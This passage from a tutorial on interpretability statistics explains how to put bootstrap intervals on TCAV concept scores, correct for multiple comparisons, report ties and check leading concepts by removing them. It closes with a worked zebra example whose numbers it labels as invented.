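With 500 runs, the difference of 0.01 is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and with 5,000 it looks certain. But if a new set of striped pictures would typically change the difference by 0.08, a lead of 0.01 is almost no evidence of a real difference between the concepts. Adding runs doesn't help to measure this variation, because every run uses the same striped pictures.

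The landscape study has a similar problem with its class inputs. About 42% of its 48 test images were from places with stoneflies, so each stonefly score comes from about 20 images. Even if the CAV were exact, a score of 0.90 from 20 independent images would have a standard error of √(0.9·0.1/20), or about 0.07. The reported standard deviation of 0.00 does not include this uncertainty because all 500 runs used the same images.

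### Resampling everything together

A bootstrap can include all three sources of uncertainty. It estimates how much a result would change with other data by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data at hand. After setting aside the pictures for checking the CAVs, the analyst would do the following:

1. For each concept, draw as many example pictures as there are, with replacement. Some pictures will appear more than once and others not at all.
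2. Draw the reference examples and the class inputs in the same way.
3. Fit a CAV for every concept with these reference examples, and score all the concepts on these class inputs.
4. Record the difference in score for each pair of concepts.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of a pair's recorded differences is its 95% interval.

With more rounds, the analyst can locate the ends of this interval more precisely, but the interval does not keep shrinking as the standard error in a t-test does.

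The concepts share reference examples and class inputs within each round so that shared errors cancel out. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 0.05, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.07 when they vary independently, but only about 0.03 when their correlation is 0.8. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap doesn't account for this correlation. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) applies the same idea by using the same resamples to compare two ways of detecting topics in text.

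If the pictures come in groups, such as several photographs of each patient, the analyst should draw whole groups. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) does this for statistics about pairs of mathematical structures. It draws structures and then uses all the pairs between them, because drawing pairs one by one would make the intervals too narrow. Similarly, 200 zebra pictures scored with 500 CAVs don't give 100,000 independent results, because all the pictures in a run share one CAV and an error in it affects them all.

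The activations and gradients don't depend on the CAV, so the network has to process each picture only once, even for ten thousand rounds. Using the difference of means also saves time. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of about 46 times over logistic regression.

The intervals are least reliable for concepts with sensitivities close to zero, where the smooth vote of α-TCAV or the mean sensitivity is steadier.

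### Correcting for the number of pairs

Ten concepts form 10·9/2 = 45 pairs. If all ten had the same true score, about two of the 45 intervals would exclude zero by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error of 5% by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs this gives 0.11% per pair, so each interval runs from the 0.056th to the 99.944th percentile of the recorded differences.

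*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) corrects for 12 comparisons in this way, using the 0.2083rd and 99.7917th percentiles of 10,000 resamples. For 45 pairs, 10,000 resamples are barely enough, because only five or six of them fall beyond each end of the interval.

The correction has to cover every pair that could have produced the main result. Comparing stripes with nine other concepts requires correcting for only nine pairs if the analyst chose stripes in advance, but for all 45 if the analyst chose it because it had the highest score. The original TCAV paper corrected for only two hypotheses, which would be far too few here.

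The Bonferroni correction is conservative and can miss real differences. Holm's method, which *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* uses for twelve comparisons, gives the same protection against false positives but misses fewer real differences. It tests the smallest p-value against the strictest threshold and relaxes the threshold after each significant result.

Other methods limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) warns that reusing samples for several concepts can break the independence needed to guarantee this limit. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) avoids this requirement by using e-values, which measure evidence against the hypothesis that a concept is unimportant. Its method also ranks concepts by strength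 of evidence, not by size of effect.

### Reporting ties

If a pair's interval includes zero, the analyst should report a tie. Ties at the top may be common, judging by a related kind of ranking. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) ranked features by SHAP value and tested how many places were statistically reliable. In the best case, the order of the top six features was reliable, but for over 25% of inputs, the test could not confirm even the top feature at a significance threshold of 0.05.

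A tie means the data don't separate two concepts, not that the concepts are equally important. To show that they are nearly equal, the analyst has to decide beforehand what difference would be negligible, such as 0.05, and find that the whole interval for the difference lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

Ties also don't always form separate groups. Stripes may tie with the mane and the mane with grass, while stripes rank clearly above grass. A table of pairs can show this pattern, which a numbered list can't.

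### Removing the leading concepts

An interval shows how stable a difference is, but a stable score can still belong to the wrong concept. The last step is therefore to remove the leading concepts and measure how the output changes. The easiest way is to subtract the part of each picture's activations that lies along the CAV:

new activations = a − (a · CAV) × CAV

Here the CAV has length 1. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses this kind of removal to test rankings of the concepts that distinguish two classes, such as beagles and English foxhounds. For 202 pairs of classes, it measures how removing the top two concepts affects the gap between the two class scores, and compares this with the effect of removing two random concepts or the top two from a ranking for one class alone. The comparison with random concepts is useful because removing almost any direction may change the output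 somewhat.

This check uses the same CAV as the score, so it can't reveal that the "stripes" CAV represents savannah. The analyst can test for that by editing the pictures, for example by repainting the zebras without stripes and comparing the class scores before and after. The edited pictures should look as natural as possible, since the network may respond to signs of editing. The analyst could also remove the two leading concepts together, in case either one is enough to keep the class score high.

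### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An analyst compares three concepts for the class "zebra", with 100 pictures per concept, 100 reference pictures and 200 zebra pictures. All three CAVs are over 90% accurate on held-out pictures. The TCAV scores are 0.92 for stripes, 0.88 for mane and 0.61 for grass. Three concepts form three pairs, so the corrected intervals run from the 0.83rd to the 99.17th percentile:

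| Pair | Difference | Corrected interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes − mane | 0.04 | −0.16 to 0.24 | Tie |
| Stripes − grass | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 | Stripes higher |
| Mane − grass | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.46 | Mane higher |

Stripes have the highest score, but the data are compatible with the mane scoring as much as 0.16 higher. Both concepts score clearly higher than grass. If the analyst had compared ten concepts, correcting for 45 pairs would widen the interval for the difference between stripes and grass to about 0.06 to 0.56, assuming that the differences are normally distributed, and stripes would still be ahead.

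These differences show how consistently each concept raises the class score, not by how much. To check the leaders, the analyst edits the zebra pictures and measures the average drop in the class score:

| Edit | Average drop in class score |
|---|---|
| Remove stripes | 3.0 |
| Remove mane | 0.8 |
| Remove both | 5.5 |
| Replace grass with sand | 0.2 |

Removing the stripes lowers the class score far more than removing the mane, although their TCAV scores are tied. Removing both lowers it by more than the sum of the two separate drops (3.8), so each concept partly makes up for the loss of the other. If the intervals for these drops also show a difference between stripes and mane, the analyst can report that the two are tied in how consistently they raise the class score, but the score depends more on stripes.
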